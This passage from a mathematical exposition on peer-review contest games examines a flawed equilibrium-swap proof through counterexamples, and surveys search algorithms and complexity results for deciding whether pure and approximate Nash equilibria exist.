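For 20 reviewers and three qualities, this bound is 20 × 9 × 231 = 41,580. For constant Q, it grows like n^Q. If payments are player-invariant, the bound falls to max(n, Q²) · C(n + Q − 1, Q − 1), because all players who choose the same quality then receive the same payment, and the algorithm only needs to find the extreme cost difference among them.

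The algorithm is correct only if every game with a pure equilibrium also has a contiguous one. To ensure this, Mavronicolas and Spirakis require payments to be *three-discrete-concave*. They write reviewer i's payment as a function Pᵢ of the load vector x, and the condition is that for all qualities a, b and c,

Pᵢ(x − eₐ + e_c) + Pᵢ(x − e_b + e_c) ≤ 2Pᵢ(x).

As before, x − eₐ + e_c is the load vector after one reviewer moves from a to c. The left-hand side covers a move from a to c and a move from b to c.

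Suppose an equilibrium is not contiguous, so that a more skilled reviewer has a higher quality than a less skilled one. The proof swaps their qualities, which leaves the loads unchanged, so nobody else has a new reason to move. If the two who swapped also have no reason to move, repeating the swap eventually gives a contiguous equilibrium.

### Does the swap work?

The proof in the preprint does not establish that the two reviewers are content after the swap. For each reviewer, the proof expresses the conditions for being content before and after the swap as bounds on her cost differences, and uses concavity to show that the bounds are in the right order. But this only compares payments with one another, and does not show that her costs satisfy the second bound whenever they satisfy the first.

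A small game shows that the conclusion can fail. Ann has skill 2 and Bea has skill 1. Qualities 1, 2 and 3 require efforts 1, 2 and 3, and cost is skill times effort. Bea's payment is always 9, so she does best with quality 1. Ann's payment is 9 if they choose different qualities and 5 if they choose the same one. Her payoffs from the three qualities are then 5 − 2 = 3, 9 − 4 = 5 and 9 − 6 = 3, so she chooses quality 2.

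This is the only pure equilibrium, and it is not contiguous, because Ann is more skilled and has the higher quality. If they swapped qualities, Bea would move back to quality 1. The payments satisfy the inequality for any three different qualities, because it then involves only load vectors in which Ann and Bea choose different qualities and Ann's payment is 9. An algorithm that tests only contiguous profiles would wrongly report that this game has no pure equilibrium.

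Requiring extra effort to cost a more skilled reviewer at least as much as a less skilled one would not repair the proof. The cost in Ann and Bea's game, skill times effort, already meets this condition, and the problem there is that the two receive different payments.

With player-invariant payments, the condition on costs does matter. Suppose each reviewer gets 12 when they choose different qualities and 9 when they choose the same one. The three qualities cost Ann 8, 9 and 10, and cost Bea 1, 5 and 9. Costs rise with both skill and effort, but going from quality 1 to 2 adds only 1 to Ann's cost and 4 to Bea's. Bea again always chooses 1 and Ann chooses 2, so the only equilibrium is not contiguous.

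Three-discrete-concavity is also much more restrictive than it looks, because it forces a reviewer's payment to be a fixed amount except when everybody chooses the same quality. If the choices of all reviewers but two are fixed, those two can occupy two of the three qualities a, b and c in three ways, giving reviewer i three possible payments. The inequality requires each payment to be at least the average of the other two, so all three must be equal. Repeating the argument with other reviewers and qualities extends this equality to all load vectors with at least two qualities in use. If the definition also covers the case a = b, the reviewer's payment cannot vary at all.

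The version for player-invariant payments also depends on the reviewer's own quality, but similar reasoning leads to the same conclusion. Proportional payments do not satisfy this version, because they always pay more for a higher quality than for a lower one in the same profile.

For proportional payments, the swap works for a different reason if participation is mandatory, efforts are evenly spaced and cost is skill times effort. Let β be the budget, F the total effort and d the gap between neighbouring efforts. A reviewer with effort f does not want to move up one level if her skill is at least

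β(F − f) / (F(F + d)),

and does not want to move down one level if her skill is at most

β(F − f) / (F(F − d)).

A reviewer's payoff is concave in her own effort, so it is enough to check neighbouring levels. Both limits fall as f rises. Therefore, if a more skilled reviewer is content with a higher effort than a less skilled one, both would also be content if they swapped efforts.

### The same search without concavity

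If payments depend only on the reviewer, her quality and the loads, the contest game is an anonymous game with Q strategies. The general load-vector search then decides whether a pure equilibrium exists, for any such payment functions and any cost functions. In Ann and Bea's game with payments of 9 and 5, it finds the equilibrium at loads (1, 1, 0). At these loads, Bea accepts only quality 1 and Ann accepts both 1 and 2, so the search assigns Bea quality 1 and Ann quality 2.

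For constant Q, the general search takes time that grows like n^Q, just as the search over contiguous profiles does. Both test the same number of load vectors, and with Hall's inequalities each test in the general search takes time proportional to n. Restricting the search to contiguous profiles would reduce only the factor that depends on Q, since there are 2^Q of Hall's inequalities. The polynomial-time result of Mavronicolas and Spirakis for constant Q is therefore true, and it holds for a much larger class of payments than they consider.

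Mavronicolas and Spirakis correctly describe the problem as XP-tractable for the parameter Q, but this does not settle whether it is FPT. The W[1]-hardness of group activity selection is not evidence against an FPT algorithm for payments that satisfy their definition. They ask whether the exponent can be reduced, perhaps under stronger assumptions on the payments.

### Many qualities

For unbounded Q, they also ask how hard it is to decide whether a pure Nash equilibrium exists with player-invariant payments in general, and with proportional payments when skills differ. They are inclined to conjecture that both problems are NP-complete.

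A theorem by Brandt and colleagues answers the first question if the payment rule can be any polynomial-time function of a reviewer's quality and the loads. They proved that deciding whether a pure Nash equilibrium exists is NP-complete for symmetric games when the number of strategies grows in proportion to the number of players. Any symmetric game becomes a contest between equally skilled reviewers if each payment equals the game's payoff plus the cost of effort. A cap on the budget makes no difference, because payments and costs can be scaled down together. The argument does not cover rules that must always pay out the same total.

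Proportional payments are such a rule, and here the conjecture fails for many natural inputs unless P equals NP. Bilò and colleagues observe that a reviewer's payoff depends only on her own effort and the total effort. An algorithm can therefore search the possible totals instead of the load vectors, using the dynamic programming method for weighted games with effort in place of weight. The game has a pure equilibrium exactly when the reviewers can reach some total with efforts that none of them would want to change at that total.

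In the game with a budget of 36 and skills 5 and 14, the search goes as follows:

| Assumed total effort | Efforts Ann accepts | Efforts Bea accepts | Sums they can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | none |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | none | 0, 1 | none |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

No row reaches its own total, so there is no equilibrium.

If efforts are evenly spaced, there are only n(Q − 1) + 1 possible totals, and the search takes at most about n³Q³ steps. With 20 reviewers and ten qualities, it tests 181 totals instead of 10,015,005 load vectors. The method needs no condition on skills or costs, and also runs in polynomial time if the efforts are small whole numbers. Proportional payments can therefore make the problem NP-complete only if the efforts are unevenly spaced numbers with many digits, as in the proofs based on Partition.

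Approximate equilibria are easier to guarantee. Bilò and colleagues prove that for any ε > 0, a contest with proportional payments and enough reviewers has a pure profile in which nobody can gain more than ε. When everyone must make some effort, this holds because one reviewer has little influence on a large total. For efforts 1, 2 and 3 and n reviewers, the bound of Daskalakis and Papadimitriou limits the possible gain to 336/n times the average payment. That is about 3.4% of the average payment for 10,000 reviewers, but 336% for 100, which is too large to be useful.

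If reviewers may randomise, each mixes between at most two neighbouring qualities in any equilibrium, because her expected payoff is strictly concave in her own effort. For equally skilled reviewers, Bilò and colleagues use this to compute all equilibria in which everyone uses the same strategy, to any fixed precision, in time proportional to Q and polynomial in n. They conjecture that approximating a mixed equilibrium is PPAD-hard when skills differ.
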